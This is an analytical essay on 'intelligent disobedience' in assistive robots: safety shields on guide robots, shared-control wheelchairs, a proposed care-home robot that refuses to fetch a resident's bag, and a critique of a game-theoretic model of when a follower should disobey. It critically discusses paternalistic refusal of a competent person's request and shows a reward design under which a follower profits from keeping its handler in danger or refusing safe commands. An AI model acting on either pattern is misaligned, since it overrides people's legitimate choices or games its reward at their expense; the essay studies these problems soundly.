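With ideal sensors, switching the shield on after training was enough. With noisy sensors, the robot did best when it had also trained with a mild shield, probably because it learned to work around the shield's interventions. Full suppression during training made learning fail completely.

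Without a shield, the robot unexpectedly did better with noisy sensors than with ideal ones. This may be due to variation between separate training runs, so small differences between the rows mean little. The rise from 32 to 92 percent is more convincing because the robot's training was the same in both cases.

Even the best robot with noisy sensors collided with something in 16 percent of episodes. It averaged 1.48 collisions per episode overall, which is an average of about nine in the episodes that had any. It may have got stuck against things the lidar could not detect, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots can cause the shield to fail even in simulation.

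The robot then guided a sighted user wearing an eye mask to the end of three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. On the longest route, it followed a curved corridor all the way after a single "forward" command. On the others, the user sometimes gave turn commands early or late, and the robot corrected them. In separate demonstrations, it got round curtains and large boxes, which it had not met in training and could not handle without the shield.

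These walks show that the parts work together on a real robot. But one person on three routes is too small a test to estimate how often the robot would fail, and a sighted person may not follow a harness the way a blind handler does.

### Hazards only to the person

Kim and colleagues' lidar scanned a flat plane from the robot's body, so a branch at the handler's head height would not have triggered the shield. Dogs have the same difficulty with overhead obstacles, which trainers in Central Europe addressed by attaching a person-sized cart to the dog. A robot's software can make the problem worse. Many guide robots discard everything above a certain height from their maps so that ceilings don't register as obstacles, which can also remove the branch.

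Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, dealt with this by giving the person a sensor too. Their "Co-Ego" system combines a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which has a front depth camera, with a smartphone strapped to the user's chest. The robot plans its path as if its destination attracted it and obstacles on the ground repelled it. The phone's lidar checks for objects near the user's upper body.

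When the phone detects an obstacle within its safety margin, it sends the robot a command to brake or turn away. The robot's actual movement is

v = A × (phone's command) + (1 − A) × (robot's own plan)

where A is 1 whenever the phone sends a command above a small threshold, and 0 otherwise. The phone therefore takes over completely instead of adjusting the robot's plan. This makes its response fast, but it could cause a different collision. In one of Liu and colleagues' own pictures, the phone detects a hanging lamp and misses a cabinet on the floor. If the phone turned the robot away from the lamp and towards the cabinet, the formula would leave the robot's own plan out of the decision.

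Six blindfolded sighted people tested the system in a hallway. Two cabinets and a chair blocked both the robot and the person, while a hanging lamp and a bent branch could hit only the person. Each participant walked the route by touch alone, with the robot alone, and with Co-Ego, and the obstacles changed places between trials.

| | Touch alone | Robot alone | Co-Ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collisions | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
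| Average time (seconds) | 41.5 | 36.2 | 52.2 |

With the robot alone, the six people had 12 collisions, an average of two each, which would fit a robot that steered them round the furniture but into the lamp and the branch. Co-Ego reduced the total to 8. This is promising, but a difference of four collisions is too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit. The system failed when people bent down to follow the robot more closely, because the phone then pointed at the floor. A rigid handle might help, since the robot in the trial had only a leash.

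Participants took 44 percent longer with Co-Ego than with the robot alone, but they felt safer and less rushed, and five of the six preferred it. The sixth disliked the extra wearable device and the changes of speed. Some participants said a collision was more unsettling when something was guiding them than when they were walking unguided. A guide that fails occasionally may therefore lose its handler's trust even if it prevents more collisions than it causes.

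The phone moves with the user's body, but designers who rely on the robot's sensors have to choose how high to check. Guide dog trainers ask for at least 1.8 metres of headroom and 0.9 metres of width, according to *GuideNav* (Hwang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Three of the six people in the Co-Ego trial were taller than 1.8 metres, so a robot that checked only up to that height could have led them into a branch.

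According to *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate* (Shen and Zhang, 2026), the makers of Xiaoyuan, a Chinese guide robot with both wheels and legs, say it can slow down or detour by itself for overhead hazards such as low branches and scaffolding. They put its outdoor obstacle avoidance rate at 96 percent or more. If that means it avoids 96 percent of the obstacles it meets, a handler who passed 25 of them would have only a 36 percent chance of avoiding them all.

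### Putting the person before the robot

The strongest later results for this kind of filter come from HexGuide, a six-legged robot with a rigid cane for the user to hold (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety*). The user steers it by pushing and pulling the cane. The robot estimates the force from the currents in its leg motors and moves accordingly, unless an obstacle is in the way.

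HexGuide's safety limits, which engineers call control barrier functions, restrict how quickly the pair can approach an obstacle. The software calculates a margin, the distance to the obstacle's edge minus a chosen safe distance, and lets it shrink by no more than a set fraction in each step. With a limit of 20 percent, a person who is 1 metre outside the safe distance must still be at least 0.8 metres outside it after the next step. The robot can move freely in open space but has to slow down as it nears an obstacle.

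A strict limit can make the planner stall. If a pedestrian suddenly steps inside the safe distance, the limit is already broken, and the planner may find no permitted movement. Fan and colleagues therefore let the robot break its limits, but with a heavy penalty. The penalty is much higher for the person's limit than for the robot's own, so that the robot protects the person first when it cannot keep both safe.

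They compared four versions in two tests. In the first, the user kept pushing the robot forward towards obstacles. In the second, a pedestrian approached at 1.5 metres per second. A trial failed if anything collided or the planner stalled for more than five seconds.

| Safety limits | Successes when the user kept pushing | Successes with an approaching pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only, strict | 10 of 24 | 10 of 30 |
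| Robot and person, strict | 15 of 24 | 15 of 30 |
| Robot only, flexible | 18 of 24 | 12 of 30 |
| Robot and person, flexible | 24 of 24 | 29 of 30 |

The pedestrian test is the best evidence for including the person in the safety limit. A flexible limit that protected only the robot succeeded in 12 of 30 trials, and adding the person raised this to 29. The pushing test is also useful because it resembles a handler repeatedly saying "hop up". The robot followed the direction of the push as closely as it could while going round the obstacles. However, the penalty for breaking a limit is finite, so the robot has a very strong preference for safety rather than an absolute rule.

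HexGuide assumes that the person is directly behind it, at the other end of the cane. Milo, an open-source robot that costs about $2,000, measures the person's position with sensors in the joint of its handle. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's learned policy with a simpler planner that ignores the handler's position, on a curved bridge and around a rubbish bin and a planter. The simpler planner led the handler into the bin or the edge of the bridge on all six runs. The learned policy never did so in its six runs, but the robot touched the planter twice and had two collisions on the bridge that required the experimenters to step in.

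Milo protects the handler partly by taking the tighter side of a gap. It would not protect them from a low branch, though, because its map excludes anything above a maximum height.

### From the kerb to the road

All these filters respond to things that stick up from the ground, but a kerb drops away. In *GuideTWSI*, Hwang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to recognise the rows of bumps that mark many kerbs and platform edges, and to stop before reaching them. Walking at 0.8 metres per second in unfamiliar places, it stopped correctly in 100 of 104 trials and never stopped where there were no bumps. In the four failures, which mostly involved harsh light, it usually stopped a little late.

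The same researchers watched a newly trained guide dog approach kerbs 14 times. It went too far five times and stopped too early four times. The robot was much more consistent than this dog, but an experienced dog was close to perfect, so the robot is not better than guide dogs in general. The robot also depends on the bumps, which many kerbs don't have.

To refuse the second "forward" at a kerb, the robot also has to judge the traffic. In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, on this task. The model rated 55 scenes from a robot's cameras on a five-point safety scale. Its ratings were correct for 25 percent of the unaltered images and for up to 45 percent of images first marked up by other software. Arrows showing movement gave the best results overall.

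AI models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current one could do. Better models won't fix the scale, which gives the lowest rating whenever a car is coming towards the crossing, whether it is 10 metres away or 100, and so treats safe gaps as dangerous.

Companies now say their robots can cross roads. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that Xiaowen, a guide robot on trial in Chengdu, recognises traffic lights, crosses junctions by itself and brakes when an electric bike darts out. The report gives no figures for how often it does so correctly. The developer of Xiaosu, the robot in service in Suzhou, told Xinhua that the robot accurately identifies vehicles. A robot also has to estimate how fast they are approaching.

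### Is filtering disobedience?

A filter usually helps the robot obey. When the handler says "forward" and the shield makes the robot sidestep a box, the handler still gets what they asked for, as when a dog steers round a lamp post. If boxes block the whole corridor, the same shield allows the robot only to stop, which means refusing the command. Repeating "forward" makes no difference, because Kim and colleagues' shield acts after the robot has taken the command into account.

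By Mirsky and Stone's test, this would be only a safety limit, because the shield doesn't take into account where the handler wants to go. But Mirsky later counted robots that override their operators' commands in shared control as examples of level 2 disobedience, alongside a dog that refuses to cross. HexGuide fits that description well. Fan and colleagues write that a guide robot must "selectively override the user's intentions" to avoid obstacles the user can't perceive, and HexGuide does this whenever it turns away from the direction of the user's push.

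Whether a filter's intervention counts as intelligent disobedience also depends on the filter's purpose. Golemo and colleagues gave Milo a final filter that slows or stops it near obstacles, mainly to protect the robot from damage. If the filter stops Milo in front of a glass door, the handler may benefit, but Milo has not disobeyed for the handler's sake. Kim and colleagues' shield and HexGuide's limits also account for the person's body, so when they block a movement, this can count as intelligent disobedience in the narrow sense of preventing a collision.

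### Reasons, routes and fast cars

When one of these filters makes the robot stop or step aside, the handler feels the movement but has to guess the reason. The lidar reading that triggered Kim and colleagues' shield would show the direction of the obstacle, so the robot could say "something on your left", but not whether it was a wall or a curtain. Milo's map labels pedestrians and other objects, and Golemo and colleagues suggest using it for messages such as "obstacle ahead in 2 meters at 10 o'clock".

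When something comes too close, a model on Co-Ego's robot describes it aloud. But the model uses the robot's camera, which can miss a hazard at head height, so the user may hear a good description of a chair and nothing about the branch that made the phone take over. Hayamizu and colleagues have shown that a robot can discuss a route with its handler, so the harder part is getting it to describe what actually caused the stop.

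A filter that checks one step at a time also can't reject a whole route, such as one that leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. HexGuide has a map and a destination and plans several steps ahead, but its limits cover only the distance to obstacles, so it would not reject that route either.

A one-step filter fails with fast cars for a different reason. Kim and colleagues' shield predicts where the robot and the person will move but treats everything else as stationary. If a step of 0.25 metres takes a third of a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 3.3 metres during that step. A car 4 metres away when the robot checks is outside the zone, so the shield lets the robot step into the road.

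HexGuide predicts how obstacles will move, but it also has to detect them early enough. In one test, its local map measured 15 by 15 metres. If the robot is at the centre, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would appear on the map three-quarters of a second before it reached the robot and handler. Since the handler takes about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane, the robot would need to detect that car at least 27 metres away before leaving the kerb. On HexGuide's longest walk, 220 metres from inside a building to the street outside, the fastest obstacle it met was a person running at 3 metres per second.

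## Wheelchairs and care-home robots: when the user may know the risk

A powered wheelchair can use the same kind of filter as a guide robot, but most wheelchair drivers can see where they are going. When a driver steers toward a closed door, the joystick can send the same signal whether they have not noticed that it is closed, have lost control of their hand, or want to push it open.

Engineers design many of these chairs for people who would otherwise not get a powered chair. About 65 percent of older people in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013, *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*), and many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because of the risk of collisions. People excluded by these bans move around less and depend more on their caregivers (Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, *Navigation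 and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*). A resident may therefore have to choose between a chair that sometimes disobeys and no powered chair.

### From stopping to steering

The simplest way for a wheelchair to assist its driver is to stop. How and colleagues fitted a wheelchair with a camera that measures distance. When something comes too close, the system blocks movement towards it but leaves all the steering to the driver, who can still turn away. If the chair stays blocked for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left", and repeats this every five seconds.

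Other chairs steer away from the obstacle themselves. Gillham, Pepper and colleagues (2018), in *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, describe one that does this by slowing one of its two driven wheels. The chair's movement depends on the wheel speeds:

forward speed = (right wheel + left wheel) / 2

turning rate = (right wheel − left wheel) / distance between the wheels

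When there is an obstacle at the front right, the system slows the left wheel. Suppose the driver steers straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second, the wheels are half a metre apart, and the system cuts the left wheel to 0.3 metres per second. The chair then moves at 0.4 metres per second and turns left by 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, every second. This is an override because the driver is still steering straight ahead.

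In a third method, the chair works out its own command and averages it with the driver's, giving the driver's command less weight near obstacles. In a cluttered space that weight can fall almost to zero. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) gives the example of a driver who turns right just in front of a doorway with people standing near it. The system rates the turn as unsafe and effectively discards it, so the driver can't line up with the door.

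Their alternative, goal blending, combines the two inputs at an earlier stage. The joystick moves an imaginary target that stays 2 metres from the chair. The software updates the target's direction, relative to the way the chair is facing, many times a second:

new angle = old angle + turn requested by the driver − turn made by the chair

If the driver has swung the target 30 degrees to the left and the chair then turns 10 degrees towards it, the target is 20 degrees to the chair's left. The software then checks whether the target is in or near an obstacle. If so, it shifts the target along a line that combines the direction the target has recently been moving with the direction out of the obstacle, giving the second slightly more weight (1.1 to 1). The software picks the safest point on that line within a maximum distance, and an ordinary motion planner drives the chair there.

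The driver therefore never controls the motors directly, but every steering command moves the target. If the driver steers right when turning right would be unsafe, the chair still uses the command as evidence that the driver wants to reach the doorway on the right.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 20 students, who used a game controller to drive a simulated wheelchair along a path marked on the floor. At a clear doorway, goal blending and the averaging method performed about equally well. When two people stood near the doorway, drivers had to back up an average of 2.29 times with the averaging method and 0.12 times with goal blending, which caused no collisions. The students also found goal blending more responsive. Goal blending still needs fairly frequent commands, and a trial with healthy students can't show how someone with a tremor or dementia would manage.

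Mirsky classes goal blending as level 2 disobedience, the same level as a guide dog's refusal to cross. That classification fits the individual joystick movements, which the chair may modify or override. In this test, however, the chair that took over the motors completely was better at going where the driver wanted.

The chairs also respond differently when the driver lets go of the joystick. Jiang and colleagues' simulated chair keeps driving forward until the driver pulls the joystick back to brake. A French chair described in *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) stops as soon as the driver releases the joystick, even in the middle of an assisted manoeuvre. A driver who dislikes what the chair is doing can therefore easily stop it.

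### How drivers took to being stopped

How and colleagues first tested their system without residents. They drove the chair at only 0.16 metres per second towards a wall, a walker, a cane, a standing person and someone stepping into its path, 20 times each, and the chair stopped every time. They then recruited five care-home residents with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Two finished the trial, each driving an obstacle course with foam walls five times with the system and five times without it.

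The first participant, aged 69 and mildly impaired, completed 10 percent of right turns without a collision when driving unaided and all of them with the system. The second, aged 62 and moderately impaired, went from 70 to 100 percent of straight stretches without a collision. Both had fewer collisions within the camera's view, though the system did not prevent them all. It could not detect anything beside or behind the chair.

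Neither driver seems to have resented being stopped. Both felt safer with the system and found driving less demanding. But the first driver followed only 76 percent of the spoken suggestions and the second only 56 percent, and the second took longer to finish the course. Two people are too few to show how common these reactions would be.

Reactions were more mixed in the earlier trials that How and colleagues also summarise. Six older people with mild dementia tried a chair with a soft skirt that stopped it on contact. One gained mobility and well-being, while another disliked the chair's slow speed and bulky appearance. In a trial of a different chair, 18 mostly older people with disabilities drove round a household course. Some could not finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it shared the steering. Shared steering was also generally more efficient,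 except for people with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the chair's steering.

This pattern makes sense because stopping prevents the collision but leaves the driver to find a way round, which they may be unable to do. A driver who can find a way gains less from the help and has more reason to find it annoying. Gillham and colleagues write that most users do not like having control taken away. They propose assistance that leaves the driver in full control for as long as possible, then adds collision avoidance, and only later adds steering.

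The French trial was larger and better controlled. Leblong and colleagues had 23 experienced wheelchair users drive three circuits with the assistance on and off, without telling them when it was on. The chair stopped about 15 centimetres from an obstacle straight ahead and steered round one that it approached at an angle. The first two circuits were too easy to show much difference. On the third, where the 62-centimetre-wide chair had to fit through passages as narrow as 75 centimetres, 14 drivers had collisions without assistance and 9 with it. The average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65.

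Eleven drivers had fewer collisions with the assistance, but five had more, and four of those five had none without it. This may be chance, or the chair's corrections may have disturbed people who were already driving well. Satisfaction and mental workload did not change detectably, and drivers took 3 percent longer to complete the circuit with the assistance.

For safety reasons, Leblong and colleagues recruited only people who drove without difficulty, and none had a cognitive disorder. Their trial shows that the system can reduce collisions, but the participants were not the people who most need it.

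### The driver who means to touch something

These trials count a collision as a failure, but wheelchair drivers sometimes hit things on purpose. They may need to touch a bed or chair to transfer onto it, and many push doors open with the wheelchair. Gillham and colleagues asked 11 drivers to count their collisions on a day when they felt well. Of the 26 collisions with doors, 19 were deliberate, compared with only one of the 33 collisions with door frames.

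On these figures, a chair that always stopped at a closed door would frustrate its driver about three times out of four, while one that stopped short of the frame would nearly always help. The share of collisions that are accidental also changes with the driver's health. On a bad day, accidental collisions with doors rose from 7 to 19, while deliberate ones rose only from 19 to 22. Two other people, driving a chair with buttons for recording each type of collision, logged 10 deliberate and 97 accidental ones over three days. So most contact is accidental, but a rule that prevented all of it would stop people from doing ordinary things.

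Pulling up to a table raises the same problem, even if the driver doesn't mean to touch it. In their laboratory tests, How and colleagues set the chair to stop with its footrests about 40 centimetres from the obstacle, which is too far from a table for the driver to eat comfortably. They left docking at a table for a later version. Goal blending would not solve this either, because Jiang and colleagues chose its settings to keep the target in front of obstacles.

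An override can therefore do quite different things for the driver:

| Why the chair is about to hit something | Does the driver know? | Does the driver want the contact? | What stopping does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver is reversing towards a person they can't turn to see | No | No | Makes up for what the driver can't perceive |
| A spasm has pushed the joystick towards a wall | Yes | No | Does what the driver wants |
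| The driver is pushing a door open | Yes | Yes | Prevents what the driver wants |

Only the first case resembles the guide dog at the kerb. It does occur, since one driver who answered Gillham and colleagues' questionnaire could not turn their head to see. Another had trouble with jerky arm movements, which is closer to the second case. There the chair overrides a command the person never meant to give, so it isn't really disobeying them.

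To handle the third case, the chair needs some sign that the contact is intended. Gillham and colleagues' buttons only recorded collisions, but a driver could press a similar button to signal one in advance. Alternatively, the chair could stop, then move forward very slowly if the driver kept pushing. A guide dog must not give way like this at the kerb, but a wheelchair driver who keeps pushing after seeing the table and feeling the chair stop probably intends the contact.

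Some drivers with dementia might keep pushing because they don't understand why the chair has stopped, so the chair's crawl has to be slow enough to be harmless even when the driver doesn't understand the risk. The crawl should not be available when the obstacle is a person, because drivers can accept the risk of a bruise for themselves but not for someone else. Leblong and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis by Ummat and Kirby in which 7.6 percent of the people affected by wheelchair accidents were people the users had hit.

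### The bag that may hold cigarettes

A driver's second push at a table is a reason for the wheelchair to give way. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a care-home robot that instead treats a resident's insistence as a reason to refuse. They wrote the proposal for a competition at ICRA, a robotics conference. It centers on Mohammed, a fictional resident with respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids, and asks a service robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room.

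The robot works through Mirsky and Stone's five steps. Its standing objective is the residents' physical and mental health, and its current goal is to help Mohammed relax. Its designers have given it three ways he might relax: chewing gum, meditating or smoking. There is already gum in the room, so the robot offers him some. When Mohammed insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants a cigarette.

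The robot then finds that either choice could harm him. A cigarette could make his breathing worse, but a refusal could deepen his depression, especially if the robot words it badly. It decides not to fetch the bag, apologises, and asks whether it can help in another way, such as with meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, the robot could simply reply that smoking is not allowed.

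The weakest step is the robot's guess about what Mohammed wants from the bag. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that he might want something other than cigarettes, such as his phone. His insistence on the bag suggests that he doesn't want gum, but it is no evidence that he wants cigarettes rather than his phone, because he would refuse the gum and insist on the bag in either case. The robot draws the wrong conclusion because its list of ways to relax does not include a phone. It could avoid the mistake by asking him what he would like from the bag.

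Paster and colleagues did not report building the robot. They listed the equipment it would need, including cameras, microphones and speech recognition, and proposed two main tests. The first is a simulation with the objectives already programmed in, so the robot only has to decide whether to fetch the bag. The second is a video game in which one person plays the resident and another plays the robot. Researchers would measure how long the pair took to resolve each request and how satisfied the resident's player was. Neither measure would show whether a refusal was right, since a robot that fetched the cigarettes at once would probably do well on both.

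The competition may not have required a working robot, since entrants in one part of the previous year's round only had to write a policy on how a home robot should make ethical decisions, according to Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022). In 2021 the judges included lawyers, ethics professors and people from industry, and the organisers also polled 172 members of the public, according to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says*. Paster and colleagues' report is the entry itself, so it contains no verdict from the judges.

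### What does the resident not know?

Mohammed presumably knows that smoking is bad for his lungs. If so, the robot can't tell him anything new about the risk, and by refusing, it replaces his judgement about his own life with that of its designers. A guide dog that refuses to cross doesn't do this, because the handler wants to avoid the car and would stay on the kerb if they could see it.

Paster and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health and that he might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. Mirsky, a member of the team, later recommended that research on disobedience start by assuming that the person and the machine have fully aligned objectives. That is reasonable for guide robots, since almost no handler wants to be hit by a car, but in Mohammed's case it leaves out the disagreement between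 him and the machine. Mirsky also notes that fields such as mental health lack clear-cut rules, and that designers there have ethical reasons to err on the side of compliance.

The harm is also less immediate than at the kerb. Mohammed would still have to open the bag, find a cigarette and light it, and staff could talk to him in the meantime. If he could walk to the other room, he could fetch the bag himself, so the robot's refusal would restrict only the residents who depend on it.

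The robot might still refuse because smoking indoors can harm other residents through smoke or fire, whatever Mohammed prefers. This can justify stopping him from lighting a cigarette, but a guide dog disobeys to protect the person who gave the command. The two cases are more alike if Mohammed doesn't know about the danger. Suppose the resident next door has just started using oxygen, which makes a fire spread much faster. If the robot told Mohammed, he might decide to wait, but it would also reveal a neighbour's medical treatment. Paster and colleagues recognise that privacy may limit what a robot can explain.

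The home's rule against smoking gives the robot a different kind of reason to refuse. In Paster and colleagues' example, the robot refuses the visitor because of the rule alone. When it follows the rule, the robot obeys a second principal, the home, whose authority outranks Mohammed's, whereas a guide dog at the kerb has only its handler to obey. The rule forbids smoking in the home, not owning cigarettes, so it is a better reason for refusing to bring a lighter to someone with a cigarette in his mouth than for keeping a man from his own bag.

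One reply is that Mohammed may not be capable of making this decision. This reply is the closest to the guide dog's reason for disobeying, because someone who can't understand or weigh a risk is in some ways like someone who can't perceive it. The same doubt applies to some wheelchair drivers. How and colleagues required consent from a substitute decision-maker for every resident in their trial, so a driver's push on the joystick may not show that they have accepted a risk.

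But a diagnosis of depression does not show that Mohammed can't decide whether to smoke, and neither does his insistence on the bag. Blind handlers know they can't see the car and chose to work with a dog partly for that reason, whereas Mohammed may deny that his judgement is impaired and has not asked the robot to make up for it. Someone who knows him would have to assess whether it is impaired, so the most useful part of the robot's answer is the offer to talk to a nurse, provided the nurse is allowed to bring him the bag.

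## The Intelligent Disobedience Game

Mohammed may want to smoke despite the risk, so he and the robot may disagree about what counts as harm. Hornig and Mirsky exclude this kind of disagreement from the Intelligent Disobedience Game, a mathematical model they presented at a workshop in Cyprus in May 2026. In their model, the person never wants the harm but can't tell which commands would lead to it, like a blind handler at a kerb. This assumption lets them work out when a subordinate should disobey and what rewards would make it do so.

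### The rules

In the game, a leader representing the handler proposes an action, and a follower representing the guide obeys or disobeys. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Moving first usually favours the leader, but here the follower decides whether the proposed action is carried out.

If the follower obeys, the pair go wherever the action leads. If it disobeys, they stay where they are and the leader can propose something else, so the basic game covers refusals but not overrides. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

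Some actions take the leader straight to the goal, some harm the leader, and others, such as walking to the next corner, do neither. The leader can recognise the actions that reach the goal but can't tell the other two kinds apart. The follower can distinguish all three. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, also gives a machine private knowledge, but it studies whether the machine will let a person switch it off.

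The payoffs for a single proposal are:

| The leader proposes | If the follower obeys | If the follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| A goal-reaching action | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| A harmful action | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Another harmless action | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

Hornig and Mirsky include the follower's −1 reward for obeying a harmful action only in a second version of the game, which they wrote as a pair of Markov decision processes. This standard format for reinforcement learning specifies the states, the actions, where each action leads and its reward.

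### Solving a single step

Suppose the game lasts one step and no action reaches the goal. If the leader proposes something harmful, the follower gains 1 by disobeying and loses 1 by obeying, so it disobeys. If the proposal is harmless, the follower loses 1 by disobeying and nothing by obeying, so it obeys. The leader gets 0 either way. Any choice by the leader therefore forms an equilibrium with the follower's strategy, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

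If an action would reach the goal, the leader recognises and proposes it. The follower obeys, because refusing would lower its payoff by 1. The leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0.

The paper contradicts itself about what the follower should do with other harmless actions when the goal is within reach. In one sentence the follower disobeys "harmful and all other actions", but in the symbolic strategy immediately afterwards it obeys the harmless ones. The symbolic version must be right, because the follower loses 1 for refusing a harmless action and nothing for obeying it.

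In this game, the leader can recognise an action that will reach the goal, and no such action is ever harmful. This combination is odd. If a pharmacy were directly across the road, a leader who recognised that "forward" would reach it would also know that no car was coming. A real handler knows only that "forward" would reach the pharmacy if the road were clear. In the game, therefore, the follower's knowledge of danger matters only before the last step.

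### A kerb, a detour and a pharmacy

To see how the game works over several steps, suppose the pharmacy is a short way along the far pavement. Cars pass the first kerb without a break, but there is a safe crossing further to the right.

| Place | Command | What happens if the follower obeys | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kerb | "Forward" | A car hits the handler | Harmful |
| First kerb | "Right" | The pair reach the second kerb | Harmless |
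| Second kerb | "Forward" | The pair reach the far pavement | Harmless |
| Second kerb | "Left" | The pair return to the first kerb | Harmless |
| Far pavement | "Forward" | The pair reach the pharmacy | Goal-reaching |

Hornig and Mirsky solve longer games by backward induction, starting at the last step and working back. On the far pavement, the handler recognises the goal-reaching command and the follower obeys it, so being there is worth 1 to the handler. "Forward" at the second kerb leads there, so it is also worth 1, as is "right" at the first kerb. If the handler says "forward" at the first kerb, the follower refuses, and the handler can still say "right" next.

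A handler who knows the route needs three commands. A handler who picks commands at random until the last step also reaches the destination, because the follower blocks the only dangerous command. This takes seven commands on average, two of which the follower refuses. Both handlers score 1 because the game does not penalize extra time.

### Safety traps

The example can be extended with a delivery yard to the left of the first kerb. The yard's gate locks behind the pair, and the only other way out is a lorry exit that opens straight into the traffic. In the yard, "forward" takes the handler through the exit and under a lorry, while "right" takes the pair along the wall, still inside the yard.

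The yard is a safety trap, which Hornig and Mirsky define as a set of states with three properties:

1. No state in the set has a goal-reaching action.
2. Every harmless action leads to a state in the set.
3. No series of harmless actions leads out of the set.

The third property follows from the other two. In the yard, the follower can refuse "forward" forever, which keeps the handler from getting hurt but also from reaching the pharmacy.

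Computer scientists use the standard terms safety and liveness. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) calls a process safe if bad things never happen, while liveness means that good things eventually do. A lift that never moves is safe but lacks liveness, as does a safety trap.

A designer with a complete map can find the traps by working backwards from the goal along harmless actions and marking every place from which the goal is reachable. In this example, that marks the far pavement and both kerbs but not the yard, so the yard is a trap. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an auditing tool for robot control programs that includes a check for traps from which the goal is unreachable.

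The one-step filters on guide robots can't reject a bad route, and they can't detect a trap either, because each step into the yard is harmless. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that get stuck in crowds. Collision limits can identify unsafe states, but whether the robots get stuck depends on a sequence of responses.

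### Does the leader always get there?

Hornig and Mirsky conclude that optimal play reaches the goal in finite time if a safe path to it exists. If none exists, the pair were in a safety trap from the start, and the follower still prevents harm. Hornig and Mirsky also find that the follower doesn't need a reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could have it attend only to safety. This is because the follower gets the same reward for obeying a goal-reaching action as for obeying any other harmless one, so it never has to distinguish them.

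The yard is a problem for the claim that optimal play always reaches the goal. "Left" at the first kerb is harmless, so the follower obeys, and the pair are trapped in the yard even though there was a safe route to the right. To avoid this, the handler must know that "right" leads towards the pharmacy. In Hornig and Mirsky's solution, the leader chooses among actions that eventually lead to the goal, but under their rules the leader can recognise only the last step. A handler who chose at random before that step would reach the pharmacy one time in three and otherwise end up in the yard.

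The result therefore holds if the leader also has a map. That is a reasonable assumption for guide dog handlers on a familiar route, since they do the navigating. It is less reasonable for someone in an unfamiliar town, who might want the guide to know the way.

### What the follower earns in a trap

Hornig and Mirsky recognise that the follower would prefer to be in a trap, because there it gains 1 each time it refuses a harmful action and the game never ends. They say the leader can prevent this by repeatedly proposing an action that reaches the goal. The follower loses 1 each time it refuses this action, so it does better to obey.

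This works on the far pavement, where the handler knows that "forward" is safe. At the first kerb, the handler would have to keep saying "right" after the follower refused it, without knowing whether "right" was dangerous. Insisting is safe in the game because the follower never obeys a harmful command. But the Israel Guide Dog Center teaches handlers not to insist, and a handler who took the refusal as a warning would try "left" instead.

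The calculations in the rest of this critique, which are not Hornig and Mirsky's, compare the rewards in the training version of the game with those in a version that keeps every penalty but gives no reward for preventing harm.

| What happens on the walk | Follower's total with Hornig and Mirsky's rewards | Total with no reward for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The handler takes the safe route to the pharmacy | 0 | 0 |
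| The pair enter the yard, and the follower refuses ten dangerous commands | +10 | 0 |
| The follower refuses "right" once, the handler tries "left", and the follower refuses ten dangerous commands in the yard | +9 | −1 |
| The follower obeys "forward" at the first kerb | −1 | −1 |

With Hornig and Mirsky's rewards, the follower earns nothing for guiding the handler safely to the pharmacy, but earns 10 for refusing ten dangerous commands in the yard. It would even gain by refusing the safe command once if that sent the handler into the yard. Training software usually discounts later rewards, which makes the total finite but doesn't remove the incentive. At a discount of 5 percent per step, refusing dangerous commands forever earns a total of 20.

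The follower can also gain by refusing safe commands when there is no trap. Suppose a kerb has three dangerous commands and one safe one, the handler picks at random, and the rest of the walk is safe. A follower that refuses only the dangerous commands scores 3 on average before the pair leave the kerb. One that refuses every command gains 1 on three commands out of four and loses 1 on the other, so after 20 commands it has scored 10 on average, and the handler is still at the kerb. Refusing everything gives the higher score in the long run whenever more than half of the commands are dangerous.

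This is a familiar mistake in designing rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, and so may make messes to clean up. A guide rewarded for each danger it averts has a similar reason to keep its handler near danger.

### Paying nothing for prevention

If the follower gets no reward for preventing harm, its total reward cannot exceed 0. It stays at 0 only if the follower refuses every harmful command and obeys every harmless one. This is therefore the best strategy wherever the pair are and whatever the handler commands. The follower also no longer gains by keeping the handler in a trap or at a kerb.

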